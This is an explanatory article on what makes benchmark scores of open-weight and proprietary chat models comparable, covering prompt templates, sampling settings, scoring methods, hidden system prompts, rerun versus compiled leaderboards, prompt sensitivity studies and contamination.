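# Comparing many open and proprietary chat models: what makes their scores comparable

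## How a comparison of many chat models is made

A chat model is a language model trained to answer messages. Several hundred are available. To find out which are better, evaluators run many of them on the same tests, called benchmarks, and rank them by score. In *BetterBench*, Reuel, Hardy and colleagues adopt a definition of a benchmark as a dataset paired with a metric, which a community of researchers has taken up as a shared way to compare methods. Developers quote benchmark scores when they release a model, and Reuel and colleagues note that policymakers have started to use benchmarks too, for example in the European Union's AI Act.

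Strictly speaking, a model is a set of weights, the numbers (often billions of them) set during training. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model and run them, but outsiders can use a proprietary model only through its owner's service or a licensed host. In both cases, the evaluator tests a system made up of the model, its settings, the service that runs it, and any instructions, filters and tools that come with that service. The score measures this whole system, and how much it reveals about the model depends on how the evaluator ran the comparison.

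### One question, from dataset to rank

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of about 14,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) uses one of MMLU's anatomy questions as its worked example. The question asks for the term for the body's capacity to keep its normal state, and the options are anabolism, catabolism, tolerance and homeostasis. The dataset supplies the question and options and marks homeostasis as correct, but it doesn't specify what other text the prompt should contain or how to read the model's reply.

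The evaluator uses a harness, which is software that builds the prompts, sends them, reads the answers and computes the scores. The harness puts each question into a prompt template, a fixed wording and layout. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks itself, compared how four public harnesses present GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and found that all four differed. EleutherAI's template includes an instruction to think step by step. The template in OpenAI's simple-evals includes one too, and also specifies the format of the last line so that a program can find the answer. Groq's openbench specifies the format of the last line but leaves out the step-by-step instruction. The template that OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models puts the question first and the instruction last.

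A chat model reads a single stream of text, so a chat template marks where the user's turn begins and where the reply should start, using the same markers the developer used in training. The template also has a place for the system message, a standing instruction that comes before the conversation (often "You are a helpful assistant."). Evaluators who run a model on their own machines apply the template themselves. If they use the model through an API, an interface that lets programs send requests to a company's servers, they send only the messages and the provider applies the template.

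The evaluator also chooses sampling settings. At each step a model computes a number, the logit, for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. Software then draws one token at random, with probabilities that depend on a setting known as temperature. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, give the formula. With logits $z$ and temperature $T$, the probability of token $i$ is

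$$P(i,T)=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

Suppose the model is choosing between two tokens, D with a logit of 2 and B with a logit of 1. It answers D 73% of the time at a temperature of 1, 88% at 0.5, and practically always near zero. The default temperatures of the four harnesses range from 0 to 1. Evaluators also cap the length of the reply and, with many recent models, set a reasoning effort, which controls how much the model works through a problem before it answers.

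The harness sends all this to an endpoint, the API address where a provider answers requests for a named model. The provider chooses the hardware and software that run the model, and it may accept only some of the evaluator's settings. Chauvin and colleagues explain that even identical requests can produce slightly different logits, because providers process many customers' requests in one batch and spread them over different machines.

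If a reply ends with "Answer: D", answer extraction picks out the D, usually by pattern matching for multiple choice. The harness then checks the letter against the key and awards a point if they match. A reply that names homeostasis but gives no letter might get no point. For open questions, evaluators often use a grader model, a second language model that judges whether the reply is correct. Evaluators also need a rule for replies that never arrive. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, retries up to 30 times, then reviews the failures by hand and withholds results affected by persistent failures, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. In an experiment on providers, Epoch AI retried three times and counted any remaining error as a wrong answer, but it does not use this rule for its regular scores.

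A model's score on a benchmark is the share of points it earns over all questions, and over all repeats if the evaluator asked more than once. To rank models across several benchmarks, the evaluator must also choose how to combine the results. Artificial Analysis takes a weighted average of nine evaluations in four categories, and each category counts for a quarter. None of the evaluations is a multiple-choice test. Most set longer tasks, and for many of those the model also needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and runs it through many steps. HELM, the Stanford project that Liang and colleagues founded, ranked models by mean win rate, which *Efficient Benchmarking of Language Models* (2023) describes as a model's average win rate over all of HELM's core tests. A model's win rate on one test is the share of the other models that it beats.

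A model's mean win rate depends on which other models are in the comparison. If model A scores 90 and 50 on two tests, model B scores 80 and 55, and a third model scores 85 and 40, then A's mean win rate is 75% and B's is 50%. If the third model instead scores 70 and 52, A's mean win rate falls to 50% and B's rises to 75%, although their own scores haven't changed and A still has the higher average score.

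### What each route to a model hides

An evaluator with enough hardware can run an open-weight model in-house, which fixes the version and gives access to every number the model computes. Many evaluators instead use a hosting company's endpoint, which is the only option for a proprietary model.

| | Open-weight, on the evaluator's machines | Open-weight, at a hosting company | Proprietary, through its owner's API |
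|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | In hand | Public, but with no practical way to confirm that the host runs them unaltered | Secret |
| Token probabilities | All of them | The top few, from some hosts | The top few, for some models |
| Chat template | The evaluator's software applies it | The host applies it | The owner applies it |
| Extra instructions and filters | Only the evaluator's own | Possible | Known for several models |
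| Model that answers | The one the evaluator loaded | The host's version of it | Can depend on the date, the account or a filter |

Likelihood scoring, a common method, needs token probabilities. The harness compares the probabilities that the model gives to the options and takes the most probable option as its answer, with no written reply. In generation scoring, the model writes a reply and the harness extracts an answer from it. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Hsiao, 2026) lists which proprietary models return token probabilities. Anthropic's Claude models never have. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro returned up to 20 per token, but Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 also returned 20, GPT-5 returned none, and GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return five, in some configurations only. Chauvin and colleagues got probabilities from 23% of the endpoints they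 could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to more than 60 providers of open and proprietary models.

A ranking of twenty models, some open-weight and some proprietary, must either use generation scoring for all of them or score the two groups differently. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), a test of higher-level mathematics, scores open-weight models by likelihood but requires proprietary models to write a number inside a prescribed tag, and counts any other form of reply as wrong. Only proprietary models can therefore lose points for bad formatting, and the scores alone do not show how much of the gap between the groups comes from that.

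Hidden instructions are harder to allow for. In *GPT-5 has a hidden system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports that he asked GPT-5 for the date through the API and got the right one, though his request contained no date. Adding his own system message did not replace the hidden text. OpenAI's guide to the later GPT-5.5 advises developers to leave the date out of their prompts because the model already has it. A hidden date is surely harmless for the anatomy question, but it can affect tests that depend on the date. *OpenAI injecting a date into the prompt breaks evaluations* (2026), a post on OpenAI's developer forum, describes a scheduling test that had to stay fixed on 6 February. The developer told the models to behave as though it were that day. GPT-5.2 did so, but GPT-5 mini detected the conflict and used the provider's date, 12 February.

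The model that answers may not be the one the evaluator asked for. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with automatic checks on every request. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) explains that a blocked request returns an ordinary successful response, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A harness that reads only the text could easily record the refusal as a wrong answer. Developers can choose to have the older Claude Opus 4.8 answer blocked requests instead, in which case part of the score reported for Fable 5 comes from another model. The API labels these cases, but Anthropic had also planned not to notify users when it limited Fable 5's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models. It made that safeguard visible after an outcry, which Willison recorded at the time.

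Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that nobody can reliably attribute a closed system's behaviour to the language model inside it, so comparisons involving closed models are sound "only in principle". They accept comparisons of complete commercial products if the owner lets users choose an exact version, keeps it available and gives trustworthy assurances of both, but they knew of no provider that met these conditions. Several providers do offer snapshots, which are dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. An evaluator who names the snapshot and claims to rank products rather than weights answers much of the objection, but still has to trust the provider.

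### Reruns, compilations and votes

In a rerun comparison, one evaluator produces every score in one setup. A compiled comparison is a table of scores copied from different reports. Other rankings use users' votes between pairs of replies instead of an answer key.

HELM began in 2022 as an argument for rerunning models, since even carefully copied published scores could not be compiled into a sound ranking. Liang and colleagues reviewed the published evaluations of more than 40 language models and found that few tests overlapped. The average model had results on only 17.9% of the 16 tests they chose as HELM's core, even after they pooled scores from all earlier papers. Google's T5 and an early Anthropic model did not share a single dataset in their original papers, and some models had no public results at all. When two models did share a test, the conditions often differed. On HellaSwag,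 a test of common-sense sentence completion, some developers had first trained their model on the task, while others had only prompted theirs.

The team then ran 30 models from 12 organisations itself, using the same prompts with five worked examples in each, and brought coverage of the core tests to 96.0%. Ten of the models were open, 17 offered outsiders only limited access, such as through an API, and three were closed to the public. The work took 4,939 runs, about $38,000 in API fees and about 19,500 hours of GPU time. No earlier table could have shown that Anthropic's model, with 52 billion parameters, placed in the top three for accuracy alongside a Microsoft and Nvidia model ten times its size, or that the open models trailed the rest on every core test.

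Later rerun comparisons made different compromises. Hugging Face tested only open models for its Open LLM Leaderboard, which avoided most access problems, and covered more than 11,000 of them before archiving it. Artificial Analysis tests open-weight and proprietary models together and keeps revising its set of tests. Epoch AI says its benchmarking hub stores the prompt, reply and score for every question in its own runs so that outsiders can check them. The hub's combined index covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks, but Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists only 13 of those benchmarks as internal evaluations. Scores for the others come from outside leaderboards.

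Most compiled tables appear in developers' own release reports. In *The novelty exposed*, Türkoğlu (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, randomly sampled from the 64 eligible reports linked in the documentation of a widely used Hugging Face software library. In eight of them, the developers reran every comparison model under one setup. In 22, they copied some or all of the comparison scores from elsewhere, and the other ten reports fit neither description. Only eight of the 40 included any evaluation by a third party. The eight reports with full reruns include Mistral 7B's from 2023 and four of the ten sampled from 2025. The 2025 rate is higher than in earlier years, but the numbers are too small to call that a trend.

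These counts are tentative because language models coded the reports and no person has yet checked the results. Two models did the initial coding, and a third resolved the differences. A script confirmed that each supporting quotation exists, and the first two models' codes matched on 82% to 93% of reports for these three items. Türkoğlu points out that copying scores is sometimes the only option, because a team may have no way to run a rival's model. A copied score may also be accurate. Epoch AI found that most developers' own GPQA scores were close to those from its independent runs. Agreement has been worse on other tests. For example, Meta's LLaMA models got quite different MMLU scores from different harnesses. Readers of a compiled table usually can't tell whether a copied score would match an independent run.

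### Moving the scores and changing the order

For any difference in procedure, a comparison needs to establish whether it changes the models' scores and whether it changes their ranking. A new prompt that adds three points to every model's score doesn't change the ranking, but one that adds three points to only half of the models may. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect* (2026), a controlled test of five software frameworks for running models, makes much the same distinction between differences that are merely detectable and those large enough to alter a conclusion.

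Prompts and settings sometimes have little effect on scores. Epoch AI ran a gpt-oss model on GPQA-Diamond with various templates and temperatures and got averages between 74% and 80%, but repeated runs of a single setup varied about as much. Older models could be far more sensitive to the prompt. When Liang and colleagues tested Meta's OPT on HellaSwag with each possible answer in a separate prompt, it scored 79.1% and was among the most accurate models. When they put all the answers in one prompt, after five worked examples, it scored 30.2%, close to guessing. The best method for one model was not always the best for another, so using the same method for all thirty models favours some of them and can change their ranking.

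## Giving every model the same prompt

An evaluator who wants to treat twenty models alike will usually send them all the same prompt. A prompt has several parts besides the question. An instruction tells the model what to do and how to format its answer. The layout covers line breaks, punctuation and whether the options are labeled with letters or numbers. Many evaluators also put a few solved questions before the real one (researchers call a prompt with five of them "five-shot"). There may also be a system message. The chat template then adds markers that differ between model families, so two models can receive different text even when the evaluator sends them the same words.

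### Four prompts for one test

GPQA-Diamond is about as simple as a benchmark gets, and the four public harnesses that Epoch AI compared still present it in four ways.

| | EleutherAI | OpenAI simple-evals | OpenAI gpt-oss | Groq openbench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the question | "What is the correct answer to this question:" | "Answer the following multiple choice question." Then a request to end with a line such as "Answer: D", and "Think step by step before answering." | Nothing | As in simple-evals, but without the step-by-step sentence |
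| Options | (A) to (D), after the word "Choices:" | A) to D) | (A) to (D) | A) to D) |
| After the options | "Let's think step by step:" | Nothing | "Express your final answer as the corresponding option 'A', 'B', 'C', or 'D'." | Nothing |
| System message | None | Varies by model | None | "You are a helpful assistant." |
| Default temperature | 0 for models behind an API | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Even within simple-evals, the models do not all get the same prompt. OpenAI's models from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.1 get the "helpful assistant" line, two Claude models get a much longer system message, and reasoning models get no system message.

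Epoch AI got scores of 74% and 80% from a gpt-oss model under different settings. The gap is about 12 of the 198 questions, which is too few to rule out chance. A test this small could easily miss a real effect of two or three points, so the result is weak evidence that the prompt makes no difference. Epoch AI thinks prompts usually matter little for current reasoning models on simple tests, and that they mattered more for older models.

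### From 76 points to a few

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) varied the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples, without changing their meaning. The accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B, an open-weight model from Meta, moved by as much as 76 points. The sensitivity persisted with larger models, more worked examples and instruction tuning (training a model to follow instructions). A format's score on one model also only weakly predicted its score on another, so the choice of format can change how models rank.

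Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues (2024), in *State of What Art?*, reworded the instructions instead and also found that scores and rankings changed. Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues (2024), in *When Benchmarks are Targets*, found that changing the order of the options or the method of selecting an answer on popular multiple-choice tests such as MMLU moved models by up to eight leaderboard places. When Gupta, Pantoja and colleagues (2024), in *Changing Answer Order Can Decrease MMLU Accuracy*, shuffled the contents of MMLU's options, every model they tried lost accuracy, some more than others.

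Some of this sensitivity came from the scoring method. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested four open-weight and three proprietary models with twelve prompt templates. Under likelihood scoring, Google's Gemma 2 scored from 25% to 90% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, depending on the template. The rankings of the four open-weight models under different templates had an average correlation of only 0.30, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. When a grader model judged written replies instead, the correlation rose to 0.92.

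On GPQA-Diamond, however, the same change of scoring raised the correlation for those four models only from 0.15 to 0.50. Hua and colleagues also had people check Gemma 2's replies to 50 of the questions, and all twelve templates led to the same verdict on only 52% of them. The template apparently did change whether the model got many of these questions right, so the authors' reading of their human checks as evidence that templates hardly matter seems too generous for GPQA-Diamond.

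Newer models are less sensitive to changes in the prompt, but how much less depends on the model and the kind of change. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) altered six multiple-choice tests without changing the correct answers. Some alterations, such as typos, affected the words of the question. Others only added padding, such as quotation marks or line breaks at the start and end of the prompt. For each kind, they recorded the largest drop in score on each test and averaged these drops over the six tests. Changes to words lowered the scores of all eight models by 6 to 10 points. Padding lowered the score of Llama 3.1 8B by 21.6 points and Qwen3 8B by 16.5, while Claude Opus 4.5 lost 1.9 and GPT-5, at minimal reasoning effort, lost 0.8.

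Evaluators rarely add typos to their questions, but they do make arbitrary choices about line breaks and quotation marks. When a ranking mixes open-weight and proprietary models, such a choice could lower the rankings of mainly the open-weight ones. Size may matter more than openness, since the three largest open-weight models lost only 5 to 11 points. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped little against changed words, reducing Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4.

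Romanou and colleagues also report that a single alteration changed the order of their six open-weight models in 63% of cases. That figure includes cases where only two adjacent models swapped places, and they ran each condition only once, so chance could account for some of the changes.

### Asking for reasoning

In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested whether a different prompt would change a leaderboard. They ran six models on seven benchmarks with five prompting methods. The baseline was HELM's usual prompt, which has no worked examples and doesn't ask for reasoning. One alternative put the same instruction into a more structured form, and another added a request to reason step by step (chain-of-thought). The other two used software to search for a good prompt for each model. One program collected training questions that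 the model had answered correctly, tried random sets of up to three as worked examples, and kept the set that did best on separate validation questions. The other program also searched over instructions. Neither had access to the test questions.

With each model on its best prompt, scores rose by about six points on average, and the models' ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, OpenAI's o3-mini led Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 77.1% to 76.3% under HELM's prompt but trailed it by 78.4% to 80.6% under the best prompts. Both gaps are smaller than the margins of error. The change on MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculation, is less likely to be noise. Under HELM's prompt, o3-mini led by 34.0% to 21.0%, but the best prompts put Claude level with it, at 35.3% to 34.7%.

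The averages over all seven benchmarks are more reassuring.

| Model | HELM's prompt | With step-by-step reasoning | Best of the five methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 70.9% | 72.7% | 73.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64.8% | 69.4% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 61.4% | 66.2% | 66.2% |
| GPT-4o | 61.0% | 65.7% | 65.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 57.2% | 64.0% | 64.2% |
| Qwen3 4B | 47.8% | 59.0% | 60.4% |

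The models rank in the same order in every column of the table, and also under the methods it leaves out. Only the gaps between them change, almost entirely because of asking for reasoning. The average over all models and benchmarks was 60.5% with HELM's prompt, 61.4% with the structured version and 66.2% once the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning. The search software added only 0.1 points to that. o3-mini had the least to gain, presumably because it reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. Giving every model a prompt that doesn't ask for reasoning therefore favors models of this type.

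### How a small change moves a model seven places

Six models leave more room between neighbours than twenty do. Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *MÖVE*, studied a more crowded table. MÖVE is a benchmark of 39 models for German public administration, and the team tested how 15 of them responded to three prompts for summarising 850 European Union legal documents. The prompts were a generic one, the benchmark's own, and a specific one that asked for four named sections. (The paper prints the generic prompt as "Translate the following text." This is probably a slip, because the scores it produced were only slightly lower.)

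The typical model's overall score differed by 0.034 between its best and worst prompts. The best and worst models were 0.242 apart, so the prompt's effect was about 14% of the spread between models. Individual models still moved by up to seven places in the overall ranking, and by up to ten on one of the three measures that make up the overall score.

A spread of 0.242 across fifteen models leaves fourteen gaps that average about 0.017, so a change of 0.034 can move a model two places. With twenty models over the same spread, the average gap would shrink to 0.013. Scores also bunch in the middle of the table, where Dalerci and colleagues found that a change of 0.01 to 0.02 could move a model several places.

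The team measured how well the rankings agreed with Kendall's tau, which compares every possible pair of models:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{pairs in the same order}-\text{pairs in the opposite order}}{\text{all pairs}}$$

Tau between the rankings from any two prompts averaged 0.68, which means that about 17 of the 105 pairs of models changed order. The strongest and weakest groups stayed separate under all three prompts, so Dalerci and colleagues advise readers to treat the ranking as a set of broad tiers. They tested only one task, summarisation, which they chose because it gives models the most freedom in how to respond.

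### One prompt for all, or the best prompt for each

A fixed prompt is easy to publish and repeat, and nobody can tune it in favour of one model. It shows how the models compare when they all get that prompt. It does not follow that they would compare the same way under another reasonable one, and adding questions doesn't solve this. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, explain why with a model borrowed from educational testing. They write a model's result on question $i$ as

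$$\phi_i=\theta_i+s(x_i)+\epsilon_i$$

where $\theta_i$ is the model's underlying ability on that question, $s(x_i)$ is the effect of the particular phrasing $x_i$, and $\epsilon_i$ is random error. Random errors cancel out over many questions. Phrasing effects would cancel too if someone chose the wording of each question independently, but the same few people usually write a whole benchmark in one style. A shared template makes this worse: if it hurts a model on one question, it will probably hurt it on the next thousand.

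Mizrahi and colleagues suggest different measures for different purposes. A developer who wants to know how robust a model is should average its scores over a large collection of prompts. Someone building a product should compare each model at its own best prompt, since that is how the product will use it. The two measures can give quite different results. On MMLU-Pro, Aali and colleagues measured Llama 3.3 70B at 64.7% and Qwen3 4B at 44.9% with HELM's prompt. With their best prompts, the models scored 68.5% and 68.6%, although Llama is about eighteen times the size. Tuning helps most where a model does badly with the default prompt, and it also helps whichever model the person tuning gives the most attention.

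Tuning can also overfit the test. If an evaluator tries ten prompts on the test questions and reports the highest score, that score includes some luck. Epoch AI warns that customising the setup for each model risks "hill-climbing", which means adjusting it repeatedly until the score goes up. The study by Aali and colleagues has a mild form of this problem. Their software used separate questions to search for prompts, but their "best" column reports the highest of five test scores for each model. Tuning on separate questions can also fail if there are too few of them. For MMLU-Pro, the software had 35 training and 35 validation questions, and one of the prompts it found lowered Llama 3.3's score to 56.5%, eight points below its score with HELM's untuned prompt.

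Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, simulated what happens when developers choose prompts for their own entries. They tested embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for uses such as search, so the effect sizes may not carry over to chat models. They had three language models generate prompts for 11 tasks, checked by hand that the prompts made sense, and ran six embedding models on about 40 prompts per task. When the fifth-place model used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults, it rose to third. If a model used its best prompts and every rival used its worst, any of the six could come first. They compare this to p-hacking, in which a scientist tries many analyses and reports the one that worked. A developer can do this innocently by submitting whichever prompt did best during development.

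When Google announced Gemini Ultra, it compared the model's 90.04% on MMLU with the 86.4% that OpenAI reported for GPT-4. Google had used an elaborate method involving chain-of-thought, while OpenAI had used ordinary five-shot prompting. With five-shot prompting, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7%. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, give this as one of their reasons for rerunning MMLU themselves. They used all 57 subjects, the same five worked examples per subject for every model and, as far as possible, the same prompt. The table shows the 13 of their 25 models with the highest developer-reported scores.

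| Model | Access | Developer's score | HELM rerun | Place out of 25, developers' scores | Place out of 25, HELM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | Proprietary | 86.8 | 84.6 | 1 | 1 |
| GPT-4 (0613) | Proprietary | 86.4 | 82.4 | 2 | 2 |
| PaLM 2 Unicorn | Proprietary | 81.2 | 78.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Llama 3 70B | Open-weight | 79.5 | 79.3 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | Proprietary | 79.0 | 75.9 | 5 | 8 |
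| Claude 2.1 | Proprietary | 78.5 | 73.5 | 6 | 11 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | Open-weight | 77.6 | 77.8 | 7 | 5 |
| Qwen1.5 72B | Open-weight | 77.5 | 77.4 | 8 | 6 |
| Yi 34B | Open-weight | 76.3 | 76.2 | 9 | 7 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | Proprietary | 75.2 | 73.8 | 10 | 10 |
| Claude Instant | Proprietary | 73.4 | 68.8 | 11 (tied) | 15 |
| Qwen1.5 32B | Open-weight | 73.4 | 74.4 | 11 (tied) | 9 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Proprietary | 71.8 | 70.0 | 13 | 13 |

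Most of the differences are small. All eight proprietary models scored lower in the rerun than in their developers' reports, by 3.1 points on average. Of the 17 open-weight models, 13 scored higher, and the average change across all 17 was a gain of half a point. A table compiled from developers' reports would therefore raise the proprietary models' scores relative to the open-weight models' by three to four points, compared with the reruns.

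It is hard to say why. Developers of proprietary models may have picked prompts that suited their models, or HELM's prompt may suit those models less well. Mai and Liang also point out that the published results for GPT-4 and PaLM 2 came from internal versions that outsiders could not test. Mai and Liang could not send the standard prompt to the Claude 2 models, because the API rejected any prompt that didn't follow Anthropic's own dialogue format. Claude 3 accepted the worked examples but replied in full sentences, so they added the instruction "Answer with only a single letter." With strictly identical prompts, Claude 3 would have lost points for the format of its answers, whatever it knew about the 57 subjects.

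### The same prompt, unequal practice

Even if every model receives exactly the same text, some might have seen the questions before, because developers train on huge collections of web pages that can include published tests. Researchers call this contamination, and one way to look for it is to write new questions. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024) did this with GSM1k, a new set of problems modelled on GSM8K, a popular school arithmetic test. A model that has memorised GSM8K should do worse on GSM1k. But comparing scores on the two sets can't detect extra practice with questions of that kind, because it would help with both.

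In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) study training practices that make a model better prepared for the test, which they do not regard as cheating. Some developers include instructions and worked answers in pretraining, the main phase of training. Others select their pretraining data by checking which mixture does best on benchmarks. Developers differ widely in how much they use these practices.

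To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues took 56 base models, which have not yet had chat training, and split them at November 2023, around the time when technical reports began to mention such practices. They then fitted this equation to the scores:

$$A=\alpha\,\max(0,\ \log C-c_e)+\theta N+r$$

Here $A$ is accuracy, $C$ is the amount of computation used in pretraining, $c_e$ is the level of $\log C$ below which models only guess, and $r$ is the score from guessing. $N$ is 1 for the newer models and 0 for the older ones, so $\theta$ is the newer models' advantage at equal computation. This advantage was 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same data for each test: about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks for MMLU, and about 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The advantage fell to half a point on each test,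 which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The extra training had improved the older models a great deal and the newer ones only a little.

Contamination could also explain the original gap, so the team tested the models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, the sentence-completion test. Evaluators usually score both by likelihood, without listing the options in the prompt. Scored that way, newer models had no significant advantage. When the team presented the same questions as multiple choice with all the options listed, as in MMLU, the newer models pulled ahead by about as much as they had on MMLU. Memorised questions would probably have helped in both formats, so familiarity with multiple choice is the better explanation. A seemingly neutral prompt format can therefore favour models trained on it.

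Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving all models the same practice before the test. In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tested this approach with 61 models on 24 benchmarks, fine-tuning each model separately for each benchmark (1,464 combinations). Without this preparation, the benchmarks ranked the models quite differently, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.52 between pairs of rankings. With it, the average rose to 0.76, and agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. This suggests that much of the earlier disagreement came from uneven preparation rather than from real differences in what the models are good at, though it doesn't prove that the new rankings are right.

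Train-before-test measures what Zhang and colleagues call a model's potential, which is narrower than what most leaderboard readers want to know. Potential matters to someone who plans to fine-tune a model for a particular job. Someone who will use the model as it comes cares how well its developer has already prepared it, and train-before-test deliberately removes that advantage.

The result also depends on the training data. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, fine-tuned one small mathematics model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500, a set of competition-style problems, varied by more than 16 points. Their alternative uses only one question with a known answer. They first train the model on that question by reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers, so that it learns the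 form of the task. They then train it on the benchmark's own questions without the answer key, rewarding the answer that most of its attempts agree on. With this method, accuracy varied by less than a point depending on which example they used in the first step. Training on the test questions could cause overfitting, but when Wang and Heckel trained on half of MATH500, scores on the other half were nearly the same.

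They applied the method to a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model and to versions of it that other teams had fine-tuned for reasoning. In the published results, the fine-tuned versions beat the original by 27 points on average. After equal practice, the gap almost vanished, although DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which was trained on a stronger model's outputs, remained consistently ahead.

Both versions of the remedy change a model's weights, so outside evaluators can't apply them to proprietary models in the same way. Zhang and colleagues tested no models larger than 14 billion parameters because of the cost. In a ranking that includes Claude, GPT and Gemini models, an evaluator can vary the format and write new questions, but can't give every model the same additional training.

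## Turning a model's output into a scored answer

The harness has to score each model output as correct or incorrect. Likelihood scoring, generation scoring and grader models all make errors, and these errors rarely affect every model equally.

### Likelihood and generation on one question

The earlier anatomy question from MMLU has the options A. anabolism, B. catabolism, C. tolerance and D. homeostasis. The prompt lists them and ends with "Answer:". Suppose the model's next token has a 50% chance of being "The", 30% "D", 10% "B", 4% "A" and 1% "C", with the remaining 5% spread over the rest of the vocabulary.

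With likelihood scoring, the harness compares only the probabilities of the four letters. D has the highest, so the model gets the point even though "The" had a probability of 50%.

With generation scoring at a temperature of zero, the model starts with "The" and might produce "The term is homeostasis." A person would mark this correct, but a program that searches for an answer letter finds none.

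Likelihood scoring can also compare the full text of the options instead of their letters. The harness then works out how probable "homeostasis" is as a continuation of the prompt, and does the same for the other three. Long words usually consist of several tokens, and every extra token lowers the probability of the whole. Many harnesses correct for this by averaging over tokens. For an option $o$ made of tokens $t_1,\dots,t_n$, after a prompt $x$, the length-normalised log-probability is

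$$\text{score}(o)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\log P(t_k\mid x,\,t_1,\dots,t_{k-1})$$

Suppose "tolerance" is one token with a probability of 0.18, and "homeostasis" is three tokens with probabilities of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9. The product of those three is 0.162, so the harness chooses "tolerance" without the correction. With the correction, "homeostasis" scores −0.61 and "tolerance" −1.71, so the harness chooses "homeostasis". The correction can also mislead, because the later tokens of a long word are nearly certain once the word has begun, whether or not it is the right word.

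*The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* argues for likelihood scoring because there is no reply to misread and no random sampling, so repeated runs should give the same result. But people who use a chat model see only its written answer, which may differ from the answer likelihood scoring selects. *My Answer is C* (2024) compared the two for six chat models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, the most probable letter at the start of the reply differed from the written answer in more than 60% of cases. *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (2025) describes two ways this happens. A reply can open with other words, as in "I believe the answer is A", or with an "A" that is only the English article. *Look at the Text* (2024) found that changes to the question also affected written answers less than first-token answers, except for Mistral, whose written answers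 already matched its first tokens.

Likelihood scoring returns an answer even when the model was about to refuse or write something unrelated. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring the Wrong Question*, found an extreme case. Their prompt quoted a multiple-choice question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D, and then asked whether 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 out of 100 readers would get it right. In 118 of 120 trials, the most probable first token from Qwen3-4B was a letter, because the model began by answering the quoted question. The five numbers had a median combined probability of about $10^{-15}$. The standard calculation still rescales their probabilities to add up to one and produces a forecast. For three Qwen3 models, such forecasts predicted a reader's success no better than chance.

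Guo and colleagues recommend adding up the options' probabilities before rescaling them. If the total is below one half, the model was probably going to write something other than one of the options. Starting the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about" raised the total above one half and improved the forecasts, though they remained weak.

The probabilities of whole statements, like those of first tokens, can disagree with a model's prompted answers. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Likelihood Ranking doesn't Scale Like Prompting in LLMs*, turned questions and options into plain statements and ranked the statements by probability. Across 95 models and ten datasets, these rankings diverged systematically from the answers the models gave when prompted. The authors conclude that the two methods measure different things.

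### What proprietary APIs leave out

Some proprietary models return token probabilities, but only for the few most probable tokens, which can be enough to compare answer letters. *MORABLES* (2025), a test of moral reasoning based on fables, could score GPT-4o this way because OpenAI's API returned the 20 most probable tokens, and the answer labels were consistently among them. The same was not possible for Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3.5 or the reasoning models in the study.

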